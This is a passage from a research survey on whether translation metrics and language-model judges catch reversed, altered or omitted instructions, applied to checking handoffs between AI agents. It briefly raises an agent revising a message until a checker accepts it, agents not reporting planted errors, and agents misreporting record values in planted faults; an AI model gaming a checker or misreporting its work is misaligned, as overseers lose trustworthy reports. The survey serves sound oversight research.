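In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-4o-mini translations to make 1,031 pairs with one error each and 334 pairs with an acceptable change, such as adding a name's Chinese characters or dividing sentences differently. The errors came from experts' study of real translations and include a missing subject or object, a wrong pronoun and a wrong title, such as "king" for "duke".

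They standardised the drop in score for each metric, so that zero appears to be that metric's average drop over all edits. Quinjica and colleagues read a negative value as a failure to penalise the edit, but it may mean only a smaller drop than average. It is safer to compare the edits within one row:

| Metric, with a reference | Object omitted | Subject omitted | Pronoun changed | Title changed | Chinese name added (harmless) | Sentences divided differently (harmless) |
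|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.32 | −0.33 | −0.35 | −0.42 |
| COMET | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.04 | −0.50 | −0.49 | −0.67 |
| GEMBA-DA | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.34 | −0.19 | −0.73 | −0.74 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.01 | −0.24 | −0.44 |

Adding Chinese characters to a name lowered COMET's score about as much as changing a duke to a king. A threshold on the size of the drop could not catch the wrong title without also flagging the harmless addition. In a handoff between agents, an error similar to the wrong title would be naming the wrong person as an email's required approver.

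MetricX-24 separated damaging from harmless edits better, and its scores changed most when pronouns were altered, as when "He might occupy the place of a prince" became "I might". Quinjica and colleagues suggest that its synthetic training examples helped, which is consistent with the large gain on omissions that Juraska and colleagues measured. No metric reliably detected wrong tenses or titles.

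The harmless edits are small, so this test doesn't show what happens when a faithful text uses quite different words. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because the two people who checked a sample of the edits agreed on only 67% of them.

Two challenge sets from WMT25 tested metrics on text that the source does not support. For CoDrift, Tan and colleagues used language models to write translations that begin faithfully and then continue with fluent but irrelevant material. Metrics such as COMETKiwi and MetricX often gave these translations high scores. In *MSLC25*, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) paired real text with an empty source and an empty reference. The metric mr7.2.1 gave all 40 texts its lowest score, but Polycand-2 and UvA-MT gave longer texts higher scores, and some of the longest scored near the middle of these metrics' range for real translations.

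Knowles and colleagues also scored six deliberately weak translation systems, the worst of which produced almost pure nonsense. UvA-MT scored that system about as high as the good systems submitted to WMT, and COMETKiwi and MetricX-25 ranked the weakest systems somewhat unreliably. These tests used Japanese-to-Chinese news, and an agent's handoff is rarely nonsense. But they show that a high score can be meaningless on text unlike what a metric's developers tested it on, and handoffs differ from news translations in many ways.

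Metrics can also score translations differently because of differences that shouldn't matter. GAMBIT+, another WMT25 set, pairs translations that differ only in whether a worker is a man or a woman, where the source doesn't specify the worker's gender. Every metric in the analysis gave the two versions significantly different scores on average. On a normalised scale, the gap was under 4% for some metrics and over 100% for one.

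### From winning pairs to flagging single texts

A challenge set asks only which of two versions is better, while a handoff checker has to judge each message alone. Suppose a metric gives these invented scores to faithful and damaged versions of four handoffs:

| Handoff | Faithful version | Damaged version |
|---|---|---|
| Refund instruction | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Bug report | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Research brief | 0.75 | 0.70 |
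| Summary of a long session | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The metric scores the faithful version above the damaged one in all four pairs, so its τ is 1, but no single threshold separates faithful versions from damaged ones well. A threshold of 0.92 catches every damaged version but also flags three of the four faithful ones, and 0.62 passes every faithful version but catches only one damaged one. The best possible balanced accuracy is 0.625. For *n* handoffs whose scores alternate in this way, it is 1/2 + 1/(2*n*). With 100 handoffs, that is only 0.505, even though the metric still ranks every pair correctly.

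The cause is that scores vary between tasks by more than the damage lowers them. Suppose the average score for a task varies with standard deviation $\sigma_b$, each text adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_w$, and the damage lowers the score by δ. If everything is normally distributed, then

$$\text{pairs won} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_w}\right), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2)}}\right),$$

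where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The variation between tasks is missing from the first formula because both members of a pair come from the same task. If δ is 0.03, $\sigma_w$ is 0.01 and $\sigma_b$ is 0.10, the metric wins 98% of pairs and has an AUROC of 0.58.

Moghe and colleagues argue that a metric should score the good translation higher by a sizeable margin. How large that margin needs to be depends on how much the scores of faithful texts vary, which a test that only compares translations within pairs can't measure. *XQ-MEval* (2026) found that language is one source of this variation, with nine translation metrics giving different scores to translations of comparable quality in different languages. In Knowles and colleagues' tests, COMET-22 also scored the good translation systems within a narrow part of its range, leaving little room to set a threshold among them.

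*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) scored translations by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong system, against a checklist and compared the results with four metrics, including COMETKiwi and GEMBA-MQM. Of the quarter of translations that each metric rated lowest, 62% to 70% scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on the checklist. Of the quarter it rated highest, 10% to 12% scored 0.6 or less. A team that flagged the lowest quarter for review would therefore spend most of its time on translations that had worked. The checklist deliberately covers more than fidelity, so the metrics may have judged fidelity correctly in some of these disagreements.

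WMT (2026) has added a task that is closer to what a handoff checker must do. For each passage, a system must decide whether the translation is free of errors, so that someone could publish it without further checks. The organisers score the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing. A high score is hard to get when errors are rare. The hypothetical detector whose flags were right about 30% of the time had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, but its Matthews coefficient would be only 0.45.

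A metric that can identify the better of two texts is still useful when an agent can write several drafts of a handoff. If two drafts have similar wording and one has lost a condition, a metric that does well on ACES omissions would probably score the complete draft higher. But it would also score one draft higher than the other if both had lost the condition.

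## How well translation metrics agree with human raters

WMT's main test uses errors that translation systems really make, rather than errors that researchers planted, as in a challenge set. It measures how well each metric's scores agree with those of people who read the same translations. Researchers call this meta-evaluation, and most claims that one metric is better than another are based on it. Most of the results concern ranking, but recent editions have included tests that are closer to deciding whether to approve a single message.

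### What the raters record

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 evaluators on 16 language pairs, with output from about 20 translation systems for each pair. The evaluators included word-matching metrics, learned metrics and general language models given only a prompt.

For 14 of the pairs, raters used error span annotation (ESA). A rater marks each faulty passage as a minor or major error, then scores the translation on a slider from 0 to 100, where 0 means broken, 33 flawed, 66 good and 100 perfect. Raters used MQM for the other two pairs.

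The two methods can penalize a lost "not" very differently. MQM generally subtracts 5 points for a major error, regardless of how much harm the error would do. An ESA rater might move the slider nearly to 0, or leave it at 80 because the rest of the paragraph is good. Two people rated each ESA translation, so comparing their ratings shows how much people agree.

### Scoring a metric against people

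To test how well a metric ranks translation systems, the simplest measure is the share of system pairs that people and the metric put in the same order. This treats a near tie like a clear win. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) also compares how certain the two rankings are. For systems *i* and *j*, a statistical test on the human scores gives a value $p^h_{ij}$, which is close to 0 if *i* is clearly better, close to 1 if *j* is clearly better, and about 0.5 if neither is. The same test on the metric's scores gives $p^m_{ij}$. For *N* systems,

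$$\text{SPA} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \left|p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}\right|\right).$$

Here is an invented example with three systems:

| Pair | Value from people | Value from metric | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| A and C | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| B and C | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

SPA is the mean of the last column, 0.87. Plain pairwise accuracy would be 2/3, because the metric scores C above B while human raters score B slightly above C. An uninformative metric gets an SPA of about 0.5 when human raters see clear differences between the systems.

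WMT25 also tested how well metrics rank different translations of the same passage, which WMT calls a segment. People often give two translations the same score, so the measure has to reward a metric for recognising ties. If *C* is the number of pairs that people and the metric put in the same order, *T* the number that both call a tie, and *n* the number of all pairs, then

$$\text{segment accuracy} = \frac{C + T}{n}.$$

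Most metrics rarely give two texts exactly the same score, so the organisers treat scores within a certain tolerance as tied, and choose the tolerance that gives each metric its best result. Suppose people give four translations 90, 90, 70 and 40, and a metric gives them 0.91, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.82. Without a tolerance, the metric gets four of the six pairs right. It misses the tie between the first two translations and reverses the order of the last two. With a tolerance of 0.03, it gets five pairs right, because the first two translations now count as tied. The last two also count as tied, which is still wrong.

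This measure never compares translations of different passages. Like the challenge sets, it therefore can't show whether one threshold would work for every message.

### The best evaluators depend on the task

The next table covers the 14 language pairs that had reference translations. YiSi-1 matches token vectors much as BERTScore does, but gives rarer words more weight. TASER-Ref prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The two controls lack information needed to evaluate meaning.

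| Evaluator | Ranking systems (SPA) | Ranking translations of one passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Control that reads only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
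| Control that reads only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

GPT-4.1 was the best at ranking systems but mediocre at ranking individual translations, where three older metrics led with modest results. The source-only control gives all translations of a passage the same score, so its accuracy of 0.193 is the share of pairs that people rated as ties. Ordering every pair by coin flip would get about half of the other pairs right, for an accuracy of about 0.40. YiSi-1's 0.558 is about a quarter of the way from 0.40 to a perfect score.

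The control that is given only the translation scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1 and COMETKiwi on individual translations, even though it can't detect whether a "not" in the source was lost. This is the most troubling result in the table for anyone who wants to detect lost intent, because much of the agreement with human raters that this test measures evidently doesn't require comparing meanings.

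Claude 4's score of 0.352 is lower than a coin flip would get. Tied scores are a likely reason. A judge that gives many translations the same round number gets no credit for tied pairs where people saw a difference, and the tolerance can only add ties, not remove them. The low segment-level results of several model judges may therefore reflect coarse scoring more than poor understanding.

### Why simple metrics did well

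Lavie and colleagues were surprised by the success of these simple metrics and offer several possible reasons. They had chosen source texts that were hard to translate. The passages were paragraphs, so there were fewer to score, and the languages and the quality of the translations varied more than in earlier years. Changing from SPA to plain pairwise accuracy made almost no difference, so the new measure doesn't explain the result.

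Some developers also train translation systems to score well on popular metrics, which makes those metrics less reliable for judging the systems. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems that were unlikely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22's SPA rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's barely changed. A handoff checker could become less reliable in the same way if an agent kept revising its message until the checker accepted it.

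The simple metrics also depended heavily on good references. In five language pairs, human raters ranked the reference translation above every system. In three others they ranked it in the middle, for example between 9th and 11th of 19 for English to Russian. Average SPA was 0.14 to 0.16 lower in the second group for YiSi-1, chrF, BERTScore and two versions of BLEU, but only 0.03 lower for GPT-4.1, which did not use references. Several smaller language models that also worked without references scored up to 0.20 higher in the second group. This comparison covers only eight language pairs, and the two groups differ in more than their references, but the difference between the kinds of metric is large.

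### Model judges lead in 2026

For WMT26, the organisers measured agreement on individual translations with Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don’t Sweat the Small Stuff*, had proposed. For translations *a* and *b* of the same passage, it takes the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores, and computes the ordinary correlation between them over all such pairs:

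$$\text{PDP} = \operatorname{corr}\left(h_a - h_b,\; m_a - m_b\right).$$

PDP is a correlation, so large score differences affect it more than small ones. A metric is penalized only slightly for misordering two translations that people scored 90 and 88, but heavily for misordering two that they scored 90 and 10. This makes PDP more suitable than counting correctly ordered pairs for testing whether metrics detect lost intent, provided that the raters noticed the loss and lowered their scores. According to DiIanni and Deutsch, PDP also ranks the control metrics correctly.

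*Hy-MT3* quotes official results for the eight translation directions that the organisers gave priority:

| Evaluator | Individual translations (PDP) | Ranking systems (SPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.426 | 0.724 |

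Model judges now lead on both tasks without using references. The change from 2025 is partly due to better models, but the evaluation also changed. It uses a new measure, and raters see three translations at once, according to the task description of WMT26 (2026). The references are now machine translations that people corrected or software selected, whereas professional translators wrote the 2025 references from scratch. A metric's figures from the two years are therefore not comparable.

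A good evaluator doesn't have to be large. The organisers' findings paper, listed in the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". This matters for agents because they may need to check thousands of handoffs a day.

### Accuracy and fluency

Human ratings of translations reflect both accuracy of meaning and fluency, so a metric's agreement with them is useful for checking handoffs between AI agents only to the extent that the ratings depend on meaning.

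*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) analysed pairwise accuracy and SPA for whole systems and found that WMT's usual meta-evaluation favours metrics that track accuracy of meaning over those that track fluency. This is partly due to the choice of translation systems. A metric that ignores fluency will agree well with human raters if the systems differ only in how often they get the meaning wrong, and poorly if they differ only in style.

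When systems that developers had probably tuned to metrics were excluded from WMT25, the control that uses only the translation improved more than any other evaluator, from an SPA of 0.572 to 0.684. Most of the remaining systems were general language models and public translation services. Scores computed without the source apparently predicted fairly well which of these systems people would prefer. Better systems may be both more fluent and more accurate, in which case fluency is a useful clue to accuracy in translation. It would be a poor clue in a handoff, because current agents write fluent English whether or not they have dropped a condition.

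*Beyond Prompts* (2026) tests separately whether an evaluator picks the more accurate translation and whether it picks the more fluent one. It also reports how many of the severe errors an evaluator finds, separately from its result on all errors. A developer choosing a metric for handoffs between agents would learn more from these results than from agreement with an overall rating, which mixes accuracy and fluency.

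### Detecting catastrophic translations

One analysis in WMT25 tested how well each evaluator could detect catastrophic translations, using a single score threshold per language. Lavie and colleagues counted a translation as catastrophic if the first rater had scored it below 10. They chose the thresholds that gave each evaluator the highest F1 on the same data, so the results somewhat overstate how well the evaluators would do on new data.

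| | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic | Estonian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% | 46% | 24% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% | 54% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% | 49% | 19% | 16% |
| COMETKiwi | 84% | 58% | 55% | 41% | 14% | 13% |
| BERTScore | 84% | 51% | 50% | 36% | 16% | 10% |
| Source-only control | 76% | 18% | 8% | 26% | 14% | 13% |

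At first sight the evaluators did well in Egyptian Arabic. But the control reached 76% without seeing any of the translations it was judging. It could do so because catastrophic translations were so common, many of them in Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. If a share *p* of translations is catastrophic, flagging every translation makes a share *p* of the flags right and misses nothing, so

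$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1 + p}.$$

When *p* is 61%, flagging everything scores 76%. No evaluator scored lower, and eighteen scored exactly that, as expected if their best threshold was the one that flagged everything. GPT-4.1's 84% is only 8 points better than flagging everything. Balanced accuracy would have shown the problem, because flagging everything scores only 0.5 on it.

The Serbian result is much better evidence. Flagging every translation would give an F1 of at most about 7%, so fewer than 4% of the translations were catastrophic. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 still reached F1 scores of 74% and 73%. However, many of the catastrophic translations had obvious faults, since some systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic. Detecting that error is only weak evidence that a model would detect a changed refund limit.

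In the last three columns, the human raters hardly agreed about which translations were catastrophic. In Russian, the second rater did no better than the control that never read the translation. With ratings this inconsistent, we can't tell how much of a metric's low score is due to the metric itself.

### Locating the errors

WMT25 also asked automatic evaluators to mark the wrong words in translations. Lavie and colleagues compared these marks character by character with the first human rater's, giving half credit for a correct position with the wrong severity. GemSpanEval, a version of Gemma 3 trained on past MQM annotations, had the best average F1 among the main submissions, at 13.5%, compared with 47.5% for the second human rater.

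That comparison needs two corrections. The second rater covered only 14 of the 16 language pairs, and GemSpanEval averaged 13.0% on those 14. Human agreement also ranged from 93% for Maasai to about 12% for Japanese and Chinese. The high figures come from languages where raters often marked a whole passage as wrong, which is easy to agree on. Without Maasai, Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian, the second rater's average falls to about 27% and GemSpanEval's to about 10%. People still do clearly better than GemSpanEval, but two raters usually mark different words.

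Which submission ranks first also depends on how the organisers combine the results. The 13.5% comes from pooling all characters from all passages. Averaging the F1 of each passage instead puts GemSpanEval last of the three main submissions, at 13.5%, and AIP first, at 30.3%. AIP prompts OpenAI's reasoning models to mark only the smallest wrong piece of text. To see how the ranking can reverse, suppose one translation has 1,000 characters, all wrong, and another has an error of 10 characters.

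| Detector | What it marks correctly | Pooled F1 | Average F1 per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 1,000 characters, none of the 10 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| Second | 100 of the 1,000, all 10 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

Pooled scores favour the first detector because they count characters, and a missing or added "not" is only three characters long. For handoffs, the average per passage is the better guide.

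Scores also depend on the rule for matching error marks. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), an entry in a task on translation into Arabic dialects, scored 0.54 when partly overlapping marks counted as matches and 0.23 when the boundaries had to be exact. In *Beyond Prompts*, two ways of prompting a model to find errors scored 27.3% and 35.5% with credit for partial overlap. These percentages are not comparable with the 13.5% from WMT25 because both the data and the scoring differ.

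WMT26 changed its scoring rule to average over errors instead of characters, which gives short errors more weight. Before averaging, the software pairs each predicted error with at most one real error and measures how far the two overlap. A major error has four times the weight of a minor one, whatever its length, so a wrong "not" counts as much as a wrong paragraph if both are major. Evaluators also get a separate field for reporting an omission as minor or major.

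### Recognising translations without errors

The closest thing at WMT to approving a handoff is the new yes-or-no task of recognising error-free translations. WMT26 counts a translation as error-free if the human score is at least 85 and the rater marked no errors. Evaluators may not use a reference, which matches the position of a handoff checker. To compute the Matthews correlation coefficient, let *a* be the number of error-free translations that the evaluator passes, *b* the faulty ones it passes, *c* the error-free ones it flags and *d* the faulty ones it flags. Then

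$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

One of the organisers' baselines flags every translation as containing an error. If 80% of the translations had errors, it would be right 80% of the time, but its coefficient would count as 0.

It is important to require no marked errors as well as a good score. The organisers calculate the score by starting at 100 and subtracting 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, so a translation whose only fault is a reversed instruction would score 90 and pass a threshold of 85.

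Official results for this task were not readily available in early December 2026. *Hy-MT3* quotes official results only for predicting scores, and Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, described their entry before the results came out. Their work shows why the task is harder than ranking. They asked GPT-5.4 for a score without an explanation and chose among prompts partly by how well the scores separated good translations from bad ones. Two set-ups that did this about equally well could still respond very differently to a change of threshold.

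Suppose one judge gives every faithful text 95 and every damaged text 90, while another gives them 95 and 60. Both have an AUROC of 1, and a threshold of 92 perfectly separates faithful from damaged texts for both. At a threshold of 85, the first judge passes all the damaged texts, while the second still catches them all. Garland and Berger preferred set-ups like the second, even if their peak performance was somewhat lower, because they didn't know how strict the new raters would be. A team that checks handoffs faces similar uncertainty whenever its agents take on a new kind of task.

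The label on a borderline translation depends partly on who rated it. In *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators each scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100, and their scores for a given translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. If the scores for a good translation are normally distributed around 90 with that spread, about 37% of annotators would put it below 85. WMT26's raters may be more consistent because they compare several translations side by side.

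### What carries over to agents

Much of the difficulty for metrics at WMT comes from languages they handle badly, or from output in the wrong language or script. Handoffs between agents are often in the same language as the instruction, and agents rarely use the wrong script, so a metric that checks handoffs would avoid many of these failures.

The success of chrF, on the other hand, probably doesn't carry over to handoffs between agents. Translation systems at WMT25 had no access to the reference translations, so a translation that shares many character sequences with a reference is usually good. An agent writing a handoff can copy the original instruction, so overlap with that instruction is much weaker evidence that the handoff is good.

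Results without references are a better guide, but WMT25 had only two such language pairs, English to Italian and English to Maasai. On individual translations, TASER-Ref scored highest at 0.528, followed by MetricX-25 at 0.514, GPT-4.1 at 0.496, and the control that reads only the translation at 0.492. The newer model judges from WMT26 are more promising, but their overall agreement with raters doesn't show how many reversals they would miss.

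WMT's ratings can't show how well metrics judge compression, because raters never have to decide whether the reader needed a missing sentence. None of these results shows whether a metric can distinguish a summary that left out a failed approach from one that left out Dana's approval.

Translation scores can also give little weight to a single serious error. According to *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), ESA scores a document by averaging the scores of its segments. If nineteen segments score 95 and one, which reverses an instruction, scores 0, the document still gets 90.25. A single error also has little effect when the metrics themselves are tested. With 20 translations of each of 100 passages, there are 19,000 pairs to rank, and a translation with a reversed instruction appears in 19 of them. A metric that ranked all 19 wrongly would lose 0.001 of segment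 accuracy, a quarter of the gap between YiSi-1 and chrF.

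## Language models as judges of meaning

Researchers measure how often a model judge overlooks reversed or missing instructions by planting these errors in texts and counting how many the judge flags. In such tests, strong current judges catch most contradictions when the prompt includes the original text, but they miss many omissions.

### Three kinds of prompt

The simplest prompt for a model judge asks for one overall score:

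> Rate from 0 to 10 how faithfully the handoff preserves the instruction. Instruction: "Refund every order under $50 in the March batch. You must not email customers until Dana approves the wording." Handoff: "Refund every order under $500 in the March batch. You must not email customers until Dana approves the wording."

A second kind asks for a choice between two texts:

> Which handoff better preserves the same instruction? Answer A, B or "equal". A: "Refund every order under $50 in the March batch." B: "Give the money back on all purchases below fifty dollars from the March batch. Send buyers no email before Dana signs off on the text."

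The third asks the judge to compare the source with the handoff and list the differences:

> Compare the handoff with the instruction. List every action, amount, condition, prohibition or approval that the handoff changes, weakens, adds or leaves out. For each, quote the relevant words and state what the receiver could do wrong as a result. If there are none, answer "none".

A score is easy to compare with a threshold, but an 8 could mean a clumsy sentence or a refund limit multiplied by ten. A choice between drafts only ranks them, even if both have left out Dana's approval. A list of differences gives a person something to check, and software can flag any handoff whose list isn't empty. However, a judge told to look for differences may report harmless ones, such as "buyers" for "customers". Asking the judge what the receiver could do wrong as a result should filter some of these out.

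### What judges missed in 2024

In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-turbo answer 500 prompts and then add specified types of error to the answers. Students vetted the edits. The set has 2,400 edited answers, including 516 with harmless changes. The table shows how often GPT-4-turbo, as the judge, missed four types of planted error.

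| Planted error | Score with explanation | Score with rubric | Choice between two answers | Score against the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact reversed | 46% | 65% | 27% | 0% |
| Number changed | 59% | 77% | 40% | 8% |
| Fact removed | 64% | 99% | 87% | 52% |
| Part of the request not done | 43% | 92% | 41% | 32% |

What counts as a miss depends on the format. In the first two columns, the damaged answer scored no lower than the original. In the third, where the judge also had a criterion and rules, it did not consistently choose the original when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. In the last, the judge gave the damaged answer a perfect 10.

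The last column is closest to checking a handoff, because the judge had a trusted text to compare with. There it missed no reversals and few changed numbers, but it missed about half the removed facts. In the first two columns, the judge had to rely on what it had learned in training, so it may have missed some errors because it had never learned the facts. A judge without the original refund instruction would have the same problem, since nothing in the damaged copy shows that $500 should be $50.

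The last column also counts any score below 10 as a detection, and GPT-4-turbo gave such scores to 37% of the harmless changes. It caught 89% of all factual errors, so its balanced accuracy was about 0.76. Llama-3-70B caught 99% of the errors but also flagged 87% of the harmless changes, so its balanced accuracy was about 0.56. These figures are rough because the harmless changes came from all kinds of prompts, not only factual ones.

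Judges sometimes mentioned an error when explaining a score but didn't lower the score for it. This happened in 36 of the 303 cases where GPT-4-turbo's score for a damaged long-form answer stayed the same. Software that reads the list of differences would catch a few errors that a threshold on the score misses.

By March 2026, language models judged damaged agent transcripts fairly well. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) had a model edit 16 transcripts to break a rubric, and people reviewed the edits. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each judged 14 correctly, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged 11 correctly. On transcripts edited to satisfy the rubric, Claude was right on 15 of 16 and Gemini on 12. These samples are too small to rank the judges reliably, but the results suggest that some judges are too lenient and others too strict.

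### Reversals and numbers in late 2026

Newer judges usually catch an outright contradiction. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tests whether models can check legal claims against their sources. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 97% of claims with reversed logic and 98% of claims that contradicted the scope of the source, compared with 91% and 95% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its accuracy was lower, at 86%, when a claim credited a statement to the wrong authority, for example by presenting a dissent as the majority opinion. The equivalent error in the refund instruction would be naming someone other than Dana as the approver. These figures cover only false claims, so they don't show how often the judge rejects true ones.

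How well a judge detects faults depends heavily on what it can read. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) started with 193 correct runs of health-record tasks, 137 by agents and 56 scripted, and made 416 copies with one planted fault each. Six open-weight judges then examined the runs step by step. The table shows the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of matching correct runs flagged. Balanced accuracy is (1 + this difference) / 2, so a difference of 0.81 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.91.

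| What the judge gets | Faults that leave the final answer unchanged | Faults that change it | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the records it received | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

No judge can detect a fault that leaves everything it reads unchanged. When the judge had the full records, the wording of the prompt mattered little. A general question, a step-by-step review and a safety checklist all gave differences between 0.80 and 0.83 for faults that left the answer unchanged. Developers should therefore make sure the judge has the complete source before they work on the wording of the prompt.

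Misreported values, where the agent cited a number that contradicted the record, were the hardest faults to catch. Showing judges the agent's reasoning lowered detection of these by 0.18, perhaps because the reasoning presented the wrong number as fact. It may therefore be better not to show a judge the sender's explanation of a handoff. Every judge except MedGemma, a version of Gemma adapted for medicine, caught all the potentially dangerous overdoses, which were ten times the correct dose. Changing $50 to $500 is an error of the same size, but there were only nine overdoses, and a tenfold dose may be obviously wrong in a way that a $500 refund limit isn't.

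Ghafouri's harmless edits only reordered fields or added a zero after a decimal, so the low false-alarm rates may not hold for freely reworded handoffs. There is also much less evidence on weakened obligations, such as "must" changed to "should", than on reversals.

Current models still make mistakes with negation in other tasks. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), models that answered a prompt correctly changed their answer for the negated version in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. Even GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated the original answer. Comparing two texts is probably easier, because the "not" stands out as a difference. The bigger concern is that the receiving agent might misread a prohibition that the handoff had preserved.

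A receiver can also avoid an error without reporting it. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), models acting as court judges received a brief containing a planted error, with the correct record available. They adopted the error in 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but with an ordinary prompt they named and rejected it in only 9%. Stating their obligation in the prompt raised that rate from 9% to 25% on average and from 53% to 84% for Claude Opus 5. A team that counts only the errors its agents report would greatly underestimate the total.

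### Omissions are still hard to catch

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on clinical notes that summarise a consultation. Checking such a note against the consultation transcript is similar to checking a compaction summary against a long session. They built 495 test pairs, each with a verified note and a copy containing one error. They removed a fact in 293 copies and added or altered one in the other 202. The judge, a GPT model with reasoning switched off, read the transcript with one note at a time.

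The first two columns of results show how often the damaged note scored below its verified twin. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Prompt | Added or altered facts | Omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Verified notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is everything supported? Yes or no | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Supported and complete? Yes or no | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
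| Supported and complete? Score 0–10 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Same score, combined from eight calls | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Asking about completeness made the judge flag more notes of both kinds but barely helped it tell them apart. With the second prompt, its balanced accuracy on omissions was about 0.54.

A Gemini judge showed the same pattern. With two of the prompts, it scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered facts but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. It was somewhat more useful on single notes, where one prompt caught about 20% of omissions with false alarms below 4%. Gemini's reasoning could not be switched off, so this gain may come from the reasoning rather than the model family.

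Letting the GPT judge reason at length raised its result on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670, on a smaller set of 131. Asking a separate question about each fact helped more. Reasoning did not help when the note restated the removed fact elsewhere. In a handoff, though, such an omission may do no harm, since the receiver can still read the fact.

To find a missing fact, the judge must read the transcript, decide what matters and look for each item in the note. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found an even larger gap when models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. The models caught 71% to 86% of planted wrong entries but restored only 10% to 15% of the valid entries the researchers had deleted. A frontier model given the full pool of candidates narrowed the gap but still handled omissions worse than wrong entries.

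Two-sentence briefs are probably much easier to evaluate, because a judge can compare them clause by clause. The clinical results apply better to long summaries, where Salle and colleagues found many missing constraints.

### Consistent verdicts can be wrong

A judge that passes the $500 copy on every rerun is consistent but always wrong. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) explain this distinction using measurement theory in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*. Random errors reduce reliability, or consistency, by making repeated measurements disagree, while systematic errors reduce validity by pushing them in the same wrong direction. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that research on model judges has paid much more attention to consistency than to validity.

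In *MAWILE*, Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) reran judges on unchanged texts, then made harmless edits that should leave the verdict unchanged and damaging edits that should lower it. The ranges below cover edits written by two models.

| Judge and task | Verdict changed on rerun | Changed after a harmless edit | Damaging edits detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, maths answers | 0.1% | 0.7% | 41–55% |
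| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, maths answers | 0.3% | 0.3–0.6% | 49–68% |
| Gemma 3 4B, maths answers | 0.4–0.7% | 3.6–3.9% | 9–10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, chat answers | 2.3–3.2% | 5.7–6.0% | 63–65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, chat answers | 4.0–5.3% | 11.7–12.2% | 65–69% |
| Gemma 3 4B, chat answers | 0.1–0.5% | 2.4–2.8% | 47–53% |

On chat answers, the small Gemma model was the most consistent judge and the worst at detecting damage. GPT-5.6 Luna's verdicts on maths answers almost never changed, yet it missed about half of the damaging edits. Some of those edits may have made an explanation worse without making it wrong, which would make the judge look worse than it is. The large differences between the two editing models also suggest that detection rates depend on how the researchers made the errors.

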